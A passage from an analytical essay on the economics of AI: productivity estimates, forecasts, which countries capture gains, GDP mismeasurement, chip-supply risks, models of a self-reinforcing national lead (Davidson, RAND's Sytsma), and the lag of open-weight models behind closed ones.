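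The modest estimates predict a small effect. Korinek and colleagues' starting values imply that AI had raised TFP by about 0.3 per cent by mid-2026, or roughly 0.1 percentage points a year since ChatGPT appeared. Realtid's *AI ökar tempot* reports a similar estimate of 0.25 to 0.5 points so far, with workers using AI for just under 6 per cent of their hours. Ordinary swings in productivity growth are much larger than a tenth of a point a year, so the data can't distinguish an effect of that size from zero. They do count against any claim that AI has already added a point or more to growth each year.

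AI companies' revenue is a further check, because customers rarely keep paying for something that is worth less to them than its price. Carollo and colleagues find that AI model developers have grown extremely fast and now account for a noticeable part of the software industry's output. But adding up every company's revenue overstates what customers spend. If an app maker charges a customer $100 and pays a model developer $60 of it, and the developer pays a cloud provider $40, the three companies report a combined $200 in revenue.

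If the $412 billion of equipment and buildings from 2025 lasts five years and has to earn 10 per cent a year, it must bring in about $109 billion a year after running costs. That is slightly more than the value of a 0.3 per cent TFP gain to the whole United States, about $96 billion. The two figures needn't match, because some of the investment serves older products, foreign customers and consumers. Even so, the companies clearly expect far more use than there was in 2026.

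### What forecasters expect

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the survey by Ezra Karger and colleagues that produced the 2.5 per cent growth forecast, also covered three scenarios for AI in 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can do half of the freelance software jobs that take a person a day. In the moderate one, it can do almost all of those that take five days. In the rapid one, it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. The economists surveyed gave the moderate scenario a 47 per cent chance and the rapid one 14 per cent.

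They forecast overall TFP growth of 1.2 per cent a year to 2030, compared with the Congressional Budget Office's 0.8 per cent. If AI accounted for the whole difference, it would add about 4 per cent to output over ten years, somewhat more than in the partial-help case above.

Even in the rapid scenario, economists expected GDP growth of only 3.5 per cent a year by 2050. That would leave the economy 25 per cent larger than in their overall forecast, far short of the 150 per cent that the formula gives for automating all work. Their main reasons were slow adoption and shortages of energy and chips. They also expected care and service workers to rise from 46 to 57 per cent of the labour force, much as the Baumol effect predicts. Their 80 per cent ranges for growth in 2050 ran from 1 to 7 per cent, so the median forecasts are very uncertain.

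Economists' growth forecasts differ mostly because they disagree about what very capable AI would do to the economy. Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026) quotes a survey finding that disagreement about AI's capabilities accounts for only 5.2 per cent of the variance in forecasts. This gives little support to the common assumption that economists forecast modest growth because they underestimate AI.

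The survey closed in February 2026, and economists would probably now give the rapid scenario better odds. By a rough average, raising its chance from 14 to 50 per cent would add only about 0.4 percentage points to their growth forecast for 2050. Different assumptions about the elasticity of substitution or the speed of adoption could change the forecast much more.

### The argument that gains arrive late

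Many economists expect the measured gains to come later, as they did with earlier technologies. Electrification is the usual example. Rinehart (2026) noted in testimony to the US Senate's banking committee that American factories began adopting electric power in the 1890s but that it did not overtake steam until around 1920.

The *productivity J-curve* explains how measured productivity can fall at first. Suppose a firm with 100 employees produces $20 million a year. Five of them spend a year redesigning its work around AI, and output falls to $19 million. The new way of working is an investment, but statistics mostly omit it, so measured productivity drops by 5 per cent. If output later reaches $21.5 million, productivity appears to jump by 13 per cent, although the firm is only 7.5 per cent more productive than when it started. AllMind's *AI to Boost U.S. Productivity by 0.9% Annually Over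 the Next Decade* reports that the economist McElheran described this pattern at firms, with temporary falls of 1 to 2 per cent.

Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Productivity, and Work*, found that American executives already see gains from AI and expect larger ones, while measured gains lag behind. The gap could reflect a productivity J-curve, or the executives could be too optimistic. The executives attribute the gains more to innovation and demand than to cost cutting, which suggests that a table based on cost savings misses part of the value.

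People can use the J-curve to excuse any lack of results if they set no deadline, but they can also test its implications. The most immediate is that firms are making large investments the statistics miss. To hide one percentage point of growth in a single year, that investment would have to rise by about 1 per cent of GDP, or $320 billion. Realtid reports few signs so far that firms are reorganising on a large scale. If that is right, shallow use explains the small gains better than a J-curve does, and waiting will not help unless firms start to reorganise.

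The J-curve also implies that early adopters should eventually pull ahead. Soto and colleagues suggest watching whether productivity rises faster in highly exposed sectors, such as finance and information, than in sectors such as construction. Productivity does appear to be growing faster in exposed sectors, but the gap has been fairly steady, so it may have nothing to do with AI. A widening gap would support the theory. The strongest evidence against it would be if firms that had reorganised around AI and used it heavily for about five years did no better than similar firms that had not.

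## Which countries capture the gains

A firm that saves money with AI may have foreign owners, foreign customers and a foreign AI supplier, so the country where it operates can get less than half of the gain. Suppose an insurer in Poland saves $10 million a year by using an American model. It pays the developer $3 million of that. Competition forces it to cut premiums by $5 million, and a fifth of its customers live in other countries. The remaining $2 million is extra profit, which goes to a German parent company after a 20 per cent Polish tax. Poland gets $4 million in lower premiums and $0.4 million in tax, if the staff the insurer no longer needs find equally productive work elsewhere.

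AI can change a country's income through four channels. The country's firms become more productive when they adopt AI. Its imports get cheaper when foreign firms adopt AI. Its exporters win or lose business as costs fall at home and abroad. If the country has model developers or chip makers, they earn profits from users worldwide.

### The OECD's trade model

Filippucci and colleagues at the OECD also put their estimates of sector gains, which are based on tasks, exposure and adoption, into a model of world trade. It covers 76 countries and 45 industries, using 2019 data on what each industry buys from the others. In the model, when AI makes an industry more productive, its prices fall and buyers at home and abroad purchase more from it. Workers can move between industries within their own country, but buildings and machines stay where they are. Once supply matches demand again everywhere,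 the economists compare each country's income with its new cost of living. They then raise the result by half to allow for the extra investment that higher productivity usually brings.

In the central case, AI spreads as computers and the internet did, and adds between 0.1 and 0.95 percentage points to annual growth in real income per person in OECD countries. After ten years, the country that gains least is about 1 per cent richer than it would have been without AI, and the one that gains most is almost 10 per cent richer. The table shows how the results vary between a slow case, in which AI spreads like electricity, and a fast one, in which it spreads like mobile phones.

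| Countries | Yearly gain, slow to fast case | Main reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United States, Switzerland, Luxembourg | 0.4 to 1.2 points | Large finance and IT sectors |
| China, India | 0.4 to 1 point | Assumed adoption 50 per cent above the US rate |
| Indonesia, South Africa | 0.05 to 0.25 points | Low adoption |
| Mexico, Colombia | 0.03 to 0.2 points | Low adoption and more manufacturing |

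The five sectors most exposed to AI make up 20 to 40 per cent of the economy in countries such as the Netherlands and the United Kingdom, but only about 10 per cent in Mexico and Türkiye. How widely a country adopts AI matters even more than its mix of sectors. If every country adopted AI as widely as the United States, labour productivity would grow by an extra 0.7 percentage points a year, instead of 0.1, even in the countries that gain least.

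The results for India and China are very uncertain. The economists' method puts intensive business use of AI in India at 0.04 per cent of firms, whereas informal surveys suggest more than 9 per cent. They mostly use the higher figure for India and China, so the model is weak evidence on whether China will gain more or less than the United States. The low results for Latin America also rest on predicted adoption rates, because comparable surveys don't exist there.

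### A country that does not adopt

A two-country example shows why cheap imports are a poor substitute for using AI at home. Country A adopts AI throughout its economy. Country B has an income of $100 billion and is too small to affect world prices. It imports $20 billion of software and financial services from A and pays for them by exporting $15 billion of bookkeeping and call-centre services and $5 billion of fruit.

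AI makes country A's software and financial services 5 per cent cheaper, which saves country B $1 billion. But A's bookkeepers and call centres also use AI, so B's exporters have to cut prices by 4 per cent to keep their customers, which costs them $600 million. If B also adopts AI, it saves 5 per cent of costs in half of its economy, worth $2.5 billion, and pays A's developers $500 million.

| Yearly effect on B | B does not adopt | B adopts |
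| --- | --- | --- |
| Cheaper imports | +$1.0 billion | +$1.0 billion |
| Lower export prices | −$0.6 billion | −$0.6 billion |
| Higher productivity at home | 0 | +$2.5 billion |
| Payments to A's developers | 0 | −$0.5 billion |
| Total | +$0.4 billion | +$2.4 billion |

B's gain depends heavily on what it exports. It would keep the whole $1 billion without adopting anything if it exported only fruit, but it would gain nothing if it exported only bookkeeping and call-centre services and their price fell by 5 per cent. Ownership also matters. If investors from A own some of B's firms and take $1 billion of the productivity gain as profit, that profit counts towards B's GDP but not its national income.

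Filippucci and colleagues tested each country in turn in the same way, assuming no AI adoption there and normal adoption everywhere else. The median OECD country gained only about 0.03 percentage points a year, or 0.3 per cent over the decade. For most countries, lost competitiveness cancelled nearly all of the benefit of cheaper imports. The United Kingdom, which specialises in finance, and Israel, which specialises in IT services, lost about 0.2 points a year this way, or a quarter of what they gain when they adopt AI. Exporters of oil and minerals such as Norway and Australia also lost a lot, because their customers can easily switch suppliers.

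The test is extreme, since no open economy will go ten years without adopting any AI. The size of the losses also depends on how readily buyers switch between countries. Still, the test suggests that a country that ignores AI is more likely to miss out on gains than to become poorer in absolute terms.

Countries might also adopt AI sooner by learning from foreign suppliers that already use it. When the economists assumed this learning was as strong as studies of patents suggest, the results hardly changed. When they made it six times stronger, Mexico's gain tripled. They chose that strength so that adoption in Latin America would rise as much as in the slowest EU countries, so the larger figure illustrates what faster catch-up would be worth and isn't evidence that it will happen.

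### Profits that the model leaves out

The largest omission in Filippucci and colleagues' model is the AI industry. They count what firms gain from using AI, but not what those firms pay for it or what its producers earn. They argue that competition will probably keep AI prices low over ten years. If it doesn't, their estimates of the gains are too low for the United States and too high for countries that buy its AI.

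If the rest of the world spent 1 per cent of its roughly $80 trillion annual output on American AI, the United States would receive roughly $800 billion a year, or 2.5 per cent of its GDP, before subtracting the cost of foreign chips and data centres. That is about a quarter of the 10 per cent it could gain from using AI at home in the central case. The American AI sector's output is still below $800 billion. Korinek and McKelvey estimate that it was about $250 billion in 2025, including sales to Americans, according to Marginal Revolution's *AI in gdp* (2026).

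The model also leaves out the possibility that multinational companies will use AI to replace customer-service staff abroad, so countries that export these services could lose more than the results suggest. However, AI translation could make it easier for small firms to sell abroad.

### Income that the statistics misplace

Some of America's income from AI is missing from GDP, the figure people most often use to compare countries. Nvidia earned about $120 billion before tax in the United States between January 2025 and January 2026, but US statistics omit most of the value it adds to its chips. Epoch AI checked each category of exports that might include this value and found it in none of them. Taiwan's statisticians correctly leave it out of Taiwan's GDP because it belongs to an American company, so it doesn't appear in any country's GDP.

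Most American companies that manufacture abroad don't cause this problem. Apple, for example, sells its phones at a markup after they enter the United States, or through foreign subsidiaries that send the markup home as a payment for intellectual property. US statistics count the markup in both cases.

The missing 0.3 points of annual growth are nearly a third of the largest national gain in the OECD's central case. Epoch AI calculates that the gap could approach 2 points by the end of 2028 if Nvidia's profits keep growing exponentially. Goldman Sachs economists had earlier estimated that AI infrastructure had added $160 billion to "true GDP" since 2022, most of which official figures did not include (Fortune, 2025).

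Gross domestic income, which adds up wages, profits and taxes, does include Nvidia's profits. But it has its own gaps, and was 0.9 per cent lower than GDP in early 2026. International guidelines published in 2025 would count Nvidia's foreign sales as American exports, but the US statistics office took five years to implement the previous guidelines.

China's export figures, by contrast, can overstate its gains from AI. AI and other technology goods made up 33 per cent of its exports by August 2026, according to *AI bust hurts Chinese stocks far more than GDP* (2026), but many of them contain imported parts. If a Chinese factory exports a $50,000 server that contains $40,000 of foreign chips and memory, China earns only $10,000. A fall in AI spending would therefore reduce Chinese exports much more than Chinese GDP.

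### Who would lose most from a chip shortage

Gains from AI also depend on a steady supply of chips. In October, Epoch AI used tables of what industries buy from each other to estimate that China is 2.7 times as exposed to chip supply shocks as the United States. Its scenarios included a shock to Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips.

Insurance Journal (2026) reports an estimate for a wider conflict over Taiwan, in which first-year GDP would fall by 6.6 per cent in the United States, 11 per cent in China, 14.7 per cent in Japan and 23 per cent in South Korea. A war would disrupt far more than chips, so this estimate isn't directly comparable with Epoch AI's. China loses more than the United States in both estimates, but in this one Japan and South Korea, two of America's closest partners, lose more than China. South Korea's loss in one year would be nearly twice the largest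 gain that AI brings any OECD country over ten years in the OECD's fast case.

China's computing power is also vulnerable in peacetime. Nearly a quarter of its supply comes from data centres it uses remotely and another fifth from smuggled chips, according to a think-tank estimate in Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard*. American controls introduced in late 2026 threaten that access.

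The United States has its own weak points, which spending figures can hide. Ruberry (2026), in *New report shows US chip industry’s reliance on China*, reports that American chipmakers get slightly more than 5 per cent of their equipment and materials from China. But China has about 90 per cent of the rare earths they need. A factory may spend very little on rare earths and still have to stop production without them.

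### Using AI and leading in it

Countries that build the best models do not always use AI the most. Microsoft estimated that 16.3 per cent of people in the countries it studied used generative AI in the second half of 2025. The United Arab Emirates and Singapore ranked near the top and the United States ranked 24th, according to the Council on Foreign Relations.

Countries rank differently by businesses' intensive use of AI, which is probably a better guide to income. The OECD estimates that an average of 4 per cent of firms in member countries use AI intensively in their core work, ranging from 0.2 per cent in Mexico to 7 per cent in Ireland, with the United States also among the leaders. By 2034, the rate could reach 30 to 60 per cent in the United States, Ireland, Israel and South Korea, but only 2 to 10 per cent in Mexico and Colombia. The gap would widen because a technology usually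 spreads slowly at first and then quickly, and the leaders would enter the fast phase sooner.

Switzerland and Luxembourg gain about as much as the United States in the OECD model without building any of the leading AI models. Building strong models also doesn't guarantee much income from them. China's best models are about six and a half months behind America's, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, but its six leading AI companies together earn only about a tenth as much as OpenAI and Anthropic. One reason is that most of the Chinese companies let anyone download their best models for free, which passes much of the value to users, including those abroad.

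Models are also only one part of the industry. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* argues that the usual comparisons overstate the United States' position by concentrating on its strengths and giving too little weight to raw materials, communications networks and devices, where China could win large markets.

### The case for lasting dependence

The OECD's results assume that every country can buy the AI it needs. In *Beware the Permanent Periphery*, Leicht argues that this access will not last. American developers have three reasons to favour domestic or trusted customers: rivals can copy a model by training on its answers, criminals can misuse it, and there may not be enough computing power for everyone. Leicht points out that the first group with access to Anthropic's Mythos model included no foreign firms or governments. By late May, a few American firms had a two-month head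 start.

A country without access would still face competition from firms that have it. In finance or cyber defence, a model that was good enough last year may be useless against an opponent with a better one. Only Americans can vote for a government that taxes or restrains the AI companies. Leicht expects the excluded countries to keep growing and even to live well by today's standards, but to become poorer relative to the leading countries and lose their influence over them.

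How serious this is depends on the length of the delay and the speed of growth. The table shows how far behind the leader a country would be if it followed the same path with a delay. The middle column uses the top of the OECD's central range. The last column uses 18 per cent annual growth, the rate for a fully automated economy in *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026), an essay from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving.

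| Delay | AI adds 0.95 points a year | Economy grows 18 per cent a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two months | 0.2% | 3% |
| Six and a half months | 0.5% | 9% |
| Ten years | 9% | 81% |

A two-month delay does little harm to ordinary business in either case, so Leicht's argument is strongest for direct contests such as cyber operations, or for much longer delays. With steady growth, the gap would keep widening only if the delay grew, for example because early access helped the leaders improve faster.

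One option is to use open models, which nobody can switch off once a country has downloaded them. A country that relies on the best Chinese ones is about six and a half months behind the leaders, which is tolerable for most office work. But the supply of new open models is not secure. Leicht sees signs that Chinese firms are moving away from free releases. Several smaller Chinese developers, including DeepSeek and Moonshot, make no profit and need to release new models frequently to attract investors, and chip shortages will make that harder. Running an open model for a whole economy also takes a lot of chips.

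Some countries without leading models control something the leaders need, though most do not. South Korean companies, for example, dominate the advanced memory used in AI chips. The Chinese company CXMT has begun making a generation of memory that the Koreans first shipped in 2022, but only a fifth of its output is usable, according to Hindustan Times. Withholding memory would hurt South Korea too, so the threat is more useful for deterring the United States from cutting off its access to AI than for everyday bargaining.

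Leicht thinks the worst response would be to shut out American AI to build a domestic industry. Firms that had to use weaker models would fall behind foreign competitors and need protection themselves, so the barriers would spread from sector to sector. South Korea and Taiwan once protected young industries successfully, but they were growing faster than the rest of the world, and Europe is not. This is a good argument against forcing firms to use inferior models, but not against keeping an open model ready as a backup, which costs far less than training a new one.

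### What delay costs poorer countries

Poorer countries have less to bargain with, and low wages weaken the case for robots there even more than in China. In Coefficient Giving's example, a robot that costs $50,000 a year saves money in Seattle, where a worker costs $65,000, but not in Lilongwe, Malawi, where one costs $2,000. If its cost halved every three years, the robot would become worthwhile in Lilongwe after about 14 years. Expensive loans and unreliable electricity would lengthen the delay.

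The essay assumes that poorer countries will be ten years behind rich ones in using AI productively. They got the internet about six years later than rich countries, and personal computers and mobile phones six to eight years later, but they have taken longer to use new technologies as intensively. A ten-year delay is therefore plausible, though nobody has measured it for AI.

In the essay's main scenario, rich countries automate everything over 15 years, including physical work, and their growth rises to 18 per cent a year. After 25 years, average income in low- and middle-income countries outside China is about a fifth of what it would have been without the delay. Shortening the delay by one year is worth $42.6 trillion in today's money, more than a third of the world's current annual output.

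Most of that figure comes from the assumption of full automation. If AI instead added 0.5 percentage points a year to growth for ten years, adopting it a year sooner would be worth about $1.1 trillion over the decade to these countries, which have 5.4 billion people with an average income of $4,200. That is nearly 40 times less. The essay also cites an IMF scenario in which high adoption raises sub-Saharan Africa's GDP by only about 4 per cent in ten years. If robots improve more slowly than models, poorer countries could gain by specialising in physical work that rich countries still need people to do. According to the essay, this would change its conclusions a great deal.

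Even the smaller estimate is worth about $200 per person, so faster adoption could justify considerable spending without explosive growth. Filippucci and colleagues recommend investing in digital infrastructure, reliable energy and skills, and keeping barriers to trade in digital services low. Cheaper access to models alone would do little for a firm without reliable electricity or staff who know how to use them.

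## Whether an early economic lead can become permanent

A country that adopts AI late may fall behind only for a while. But some researchers think a small early lead could grow until no rival could close it, either because economic growth would speed up or because the leader could spend its extra income on getting further ahead.

### Steady and accelerating growth

Suppose country B follows the same path as country A, one year later. If both grow by 10 per cent a year, A's economy is always 10 per cent larger than B's.

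Now suppose growth accelerates, and A's output follows this formula:

> output after t years = 1,000 ÷ (10 − t)

A starts at 100 and at first grows 10 per cent a year. Its growth rate rises in proportion to its output, so the rate reaches 20 per cent when output has doubled and 100 per cent when it has risen tenfold. B is still one year behind.

| Year | A's output | B's output | A's lead | A's lead with steady growth |
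| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100 | 91 | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 200 | 167 | 20% | 10% |
| 8 | 500 | 333 | 50% | 10% |
| 9 | 1,000 | 500 | 100% | 10% |
| 9.5 | 2,000 | 667 | 200% | 10% |

The length of the delay never changes, but each year of delay costs B more over time. Starting with a smaller economy has the same effect here as starting late, because a country that starts 9 per cent smaller is exactly one year behind on the same path.

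The formula gives infinite output in year 10, so growth must slow down before then. Suppose neither economy can grow beyond 2,000. A reaches that limit after nine and a half years, when its output is three times B's, and B catches up a year later. Accelerating growth can therefore make a lead very large without making it permanent. To make its lead permanent, A would have to use it while it lasts, either to hold B back or to take something that B can't get later.

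### Davidson's argument

Tom Davidson argued in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) that the country leading in AI might come to produce over 99 per cent of the world's output without attacking anyone. He models an economy in which AI does all mental and physical work and output pays for more chips and robots. He acknowledges that most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth this much, and he deliberately leaves out the possibility that other countries would respond with force.

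The first obstacle to a permanent lead is trade. Countries that trade freely grow more like one large economy, so the biggest trading bloc pulls ahead, even if it doesn't include the biggest country. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, so the other countries could outgrow it by trading among themselves. A leader therefore needs more than half of world output before it can cut the others off without being outgrown. Davidson thinks AI could take the United States past half, because Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution. If the ratio of American output to everyone else's rose eightfold, from 1:3 to 8:3, the American share would be about 73 per cent. But Britain's share later fell as other countries industrialised.

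No country can make everything it needs. The United States, for example, would have to rediscover much of what the Dutch company ASML knows before it could make advanced chips alone. Davidson responds by imagining a sudden break in trade that cuts every country's output to a third, which would leave the leader's share unchanged. If output then doubled every year, the leader would recover in about 19 months. The leader could also separate gradually and accept slower growth for a while, or use the threat of a break to negotiate better terms. Davidson's answer works only if very fast growth has already begun, since few governments would survive such a large fall in output by promising a later boom.

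Davidson finds the spread of technology the hardest objection to answer. A leader has to discover new technologies, while followers can copy them, as Japan and China did when they grew much faster than the United States in the 20th century. Rivals can train their models on the answers of any AI the leader sells, and they can take apart the leader's robots to learn how they work. To stop this, a government would have to block sales its own companies want to make.

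He expects a lot of copying by default, because most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, and American AI would earn the most by directing production there. For example, it might show workers in German factories how to build better robots. Those robots, and the next generation they built, would then be in Germany. Two of his conditions therefore seem to conflict, because a country that wants more than half of world output has a strong reason to sell its AI everywhere, but would have to stop selling it to stay ahead.

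An alliance avoids part of this problem, since the United States and its allies already produce more than half of world output. Davidson thinks the most likely way for one group to outgrow the rest is through an alliance that restricts authoritarian countries' access to AI. But its members would have to trust each other, because if 51 of 100 equal partners can leave the other 49 behind, 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Davidson replies that a shared ideology could hold an alliance together, and that a single country's government could stop part of its own economy from breaking away.

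Even a successful leader would lose its advantage once technology reached its limits and others caught up, as B does in the example. Davidson argues that a leader could keep its advantage permanently by claiming most of the sun's energy in space, since only about a billionth of that energy reaches the Earth. He leaves open whether a country with 60 per cent of world output could take much more than 60 per cent of the resources in space.

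Davidson thinks the leading country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large, well-coordinated effort to stop technology from spreading, and he doesn't know whether any country would make that effort. He thinks a single company is less likely to succeed. A company with $1 trillion of equipment would need almost nine doublings to overtake the rest of the world's $400 trillion. At one doubling a year, which is his estimate for the period just after AI can do all work, that would take nearly nine years, and the company would have to finish before rivals matched its AI.

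### RAND's model of a self-reinforcing lead

Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report from the research organisation RAND, models how a lead could feed on itself. A *decisive economic advantage* is his term for a lead that keeps growing by itself, so that rivals fall further behind over time. It doesn't imply military power. The model has a leader and a follower, which can be countries or blocs, and assumes that AI can do any work a person can. It tracks four gaps between them:

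- **Technology:** how good each side's AI is.
- **Deployment:** how widely each side uses AI in production.
- **Hardware:** how many chips, data centres and power supplies each side has for running AI.
- **Capital:** how much other equipment each side has, such as factories and machines.

Each gap is the logarithm of a ratio, so zero means the two sides are equal and 0.7 means the leader has about twice as much. The income gap is 0.3 times the capital gap plus 0.7 times the sum of the technology and deployment gaps.

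The leader begins with a temporary advantage that lasts between 3 and 24 months. After that, the gaps affect each other. Better AI gets wider use, and wider use produces experience that improves the AI. Higher income pays for more hardware, which allows wider use again. Meanwhile the follower copies and invests, which tends to shrink every gap. When hardware is plentiful, the two central equations are:

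> yearly change in technology gap = λx × technology gap + β × deployment gap
>
> yearly change in deployment gap = ρ × technology gap + λz × deployment gap

A negative λx or λz means that the gap would fade by itself. At −0.14, for example, it would halve in about five years. β measures how much the leader's AI improves through wider use, and ρ measures how much better AI widens its use. The lead dies out if both of these conditions hold:

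> λx + λz < 0 and λx × λz > β × ρ

A lead dies out only if the gaps tend to fade on average and this fading is stronger than the loop between technology and use. Suppose λx and λz are both −0.14, so their product is about 0.02. If β and ρ are both 0.1, their product is 0.01 and the lead dies out. If both are 0.2, their product is 0.04 and the lead keeps growing, even though each gap would fade without the other. A lead can therefore become self-reinforcing without AI that improves itself.

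In the model, a positive λx means that AI progress is self-reinforcing. The leader uses its better AI to advance faster than the follower can copy, so the lead always grows. As the discussion of research showed, it is uncertain whether AI research can reinforce itself in this way.

When hardware is scarce, the main loop runs through income and investment instead. The lead then dies out if λx × (λh + μ) is greater than β × μ, where λh is the rate at which the hardware gap fades and μ is how strongly extra income increases hardware. Sytsma sets μ so that 0.01 corresponds to spending about 1 per cent of GDP on AI infrastructure. The table shows how strong learning from use would have to be for the lead to grow, with λx at −0.15 and λh at −0.2.

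| Spending on AI infrastructure | Lead grows if β is above |
| --- | --- |
| 1.4% of GDP, the US level in early 2026 | 2.0 |
| 5% of GDP | 0.45 |
| 10% of GDP | 0.15 |

Sytsma never lets β exceed 1, so with these fading rates this loop could not sustain a lead at today's level of spending, though it could at wartime levels. Slow investment in ordinary factories and machines delays a growing lead but doesn't stop it.

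### What the simulations found

Nobody knows the true values of most of these parameters, so Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with values drawn at random from wide ranges.

| Outcome | Share of runs |
| --- | --- |
| The lead dies out | 21% |
| The lead feeds on itself but stays below a hundredfold income gap after 20 years | 28% |
| The leader becomes at least 100 times as rich within 20 years | 51% |

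To become 100 times as rich as an initially equal rival in 20 years, a country must grow about 26 percentage points a year faster. AI progress was self-reinforcing in 96 per cent of the model runs that reached this 100-fold lead, and those runs took about ten years on average to reach it. Nearly all the others reached it more slowly, by reinvesting income in hardware. Only two runs reached it mainly through the loop between technology and use, because hardware shortages soon limited wider use.

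A longer head start made extreme gaps more common but hardly changed how often the lead disappeared. With fast investment, extending the head start from 3 to 24 months raised the share of hundredfold gaps from 46 to 62 per cent.

### Why the shares are not probabilities

Sytsma drew λx evenly from −0.30 to 0.50. AI progress is self-reinforcing from the start when λx is positive, as it was in about 62 per cent of runs. Based on the counts, roughly 78 per cent of those runs reached a hundredfold gap, compared with about 5 per cent of the others. If the chance of self-reinforcing progress were 20 per cent and nothing else changed, the chance of a hundredfold gap would fall from 51 per cent to about 20 per cent.

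The upper limit of 0.50 for λx is also doubtful. Sytsma starts from AI software that doubles in efficiency every six months and assumes that automated research makes this four times as fast, that half of the progress matters to the economy, and that a quarter of the speed-up survives copying by rivals. This gives the speed at which a gap would open, but the model multiplies the existing gap by λx. The two match only when the leader's AI is about 2.7 times as good as the follower's. Beyond that point, the lead grows faster in the model than the calculation supports. With λx at 0.50, a leader whose AI was twice as good would be 4 times as good after 17 months, 16 times after 33 months and 256 times after 50 months, even without the other loops.

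Even less evidence supports the ranges for β and ρ. Sytsma says there is no precedent for measuring either and draws both evenly from 0 to 1. With those ranges, about 86 per cent of draws without self-reinforcing AI still fail the stability condition when hardware is plentiful. If β and ρ ranged only from 0 to 0.2, about 17 per cent would fail. Many of the leads in the simulations died out anyway, mainly because of hardware shortages.

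Sytsma counts the middle group of runs as decisive advantages because the lead is self-reinforcing, but after 20 years the leader is on average only 1.3 times as rich as the follower. That gap is equivalent to about 1.3 percentage points of extra growth a year. Changes in policy or technology could easily reverse the lead over such a period.

The model also leaves out trade between the two sides and keeps every parameter constant. Sytsma notes that if followers caught up faster when they were further behind, some leads that grow forever in the model would settle at a large but fixed size.

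### Whether a follower could stop the process

Sytsma also tested two policies that a follower might adopt once the leader was five times as rich. *Full-stack denial* restricts the leader's access to chips and slows its expansion of hardware. *Ecosystem containment* keeps the leader's AI out of other markets, for example through technical standards and procurement rules. The table shows how many of the hundredfold gaps each policy prevented within the 20 years.

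| Policy | With self-reinforcing AI | Without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full-stack denial, medium | 6% | 68% |
| Full-stack denial, strong | 12% | 93% |
| Ecosystem containment, medium | Under 1% | 15% |
| Ecosystem containment, strong | Under 1% | 19% |

When medium denial failed to prevent a hundredfold gap, it delayed the gap by about one year with self-reinforcing AI and five years without it. Denial was more effective when it began sooner. With self-reinforcing AI, strong denial prevented about a quarter of the hundredfold gaps when it began at the smallest gap tested.

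The first column follows largely from Sytsma's assumptions. Medium denial lowers λx by only 0.04, so a run that starts at 0.25 continues at 0.21 and the lead still grows. A policy that did more to slow the leader's research or speed up copying could have a much larger effect. The second column covers only about 80 runs, and the benefit of acting early depends partly on the 20-year limit. In equations like these, whether a gap eventually shrinks depends mostly on the parameters, not the gap's size, so early action often just delays a hundredfold gap until after year 20.

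In practice, a country with a fifth of the leader's income could restrict the leader's access to hardware only if it controlled a chokepoint, such as rare earths. In the simulations, the policies also cost the follower nothing, and the leader doesn't retaliate.

### How fast leads in AI erode

The easiest lead to measure is the one that closed models have over open models. People can use closed models only through the developer's service. The best open models are Chinese, so this is also a rough measure of the American lead over China. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found that on 3 December the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the best closed models. Amazon's Ergo, an American open model, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI found that the gap averaged four months from January to May 2026, compared with three months from 2023 to October 2025. On a stricter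 test of when an open model has caught up, the more recent gap was six months.

Gaps are longer on some other tests. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a gap of six to seven months in cyber ability in October and about seven months in reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. *How far behind are open models?* reports a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. Developers of open models may tune them more heavily to public tests, so Raschka's three months could understate the gap in ordinary work.

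One good result from a rival can also make a lead look shorter than it is. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that in May Anthropic's chief executive put China 6 to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber abilities. Ten weeks later Moonshot released Kimi K3, which rivalled the leading American models on key benchmarks. But Epoch AI's October figure for the cyber gap is still within the 6 to 12 month range.

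It is unclear whether the gap between open and closed models is narrowing. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, found that the gap in cyber abilities had narrowed to between four and seven months, from six to ten through most of 2025, but Epoch AI's measure of general ability showed the gap widening slightly. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that the length of task a model can handle doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. At those rates, open models would close Mozilla's 4.4-month gap in about 11 months. Such projections have a poor record. Dborin's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* made its prediction from a similar comparison of open and closed models, but on the predicted day Raschka measured the 93-day gap.

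Followers keep up with far less computing power, which is stronger evidence of copying than a steady delay. The delay could stay steady simply because both sides are advancing at the same speed. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, so something other than computing must make up for much of that gap.

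Followers might catch up through *distillation*, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude. Epoch AI estimates that distillation can cut the computing a developer needs several-fold, but probably not tenfold. Small models learn less from a strong one than larger models do. DeepSeek's R1 model scored 80 per cent on a mathematics test. Of the models trained on its answers, one with 32 billion parameters scored 73 per cent and one with 1.5 billion scored 29 per cent. Developers still need to do their own trial-and-error training to build strong reasoning.

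Followers can reproduce a leader's methods as well as train on its models' outputs, which is called distillation. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2 within seven months, and several companies built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first. The newsletter Interconnects argues that distillation contributed at most a relatively small part of the ability of Moonshot's Kimi K3, and credits the company's work on data, algorithms and training. If so, distillation may not be essential, and stopping it would lengthen the gap less than many people in Washington hope.

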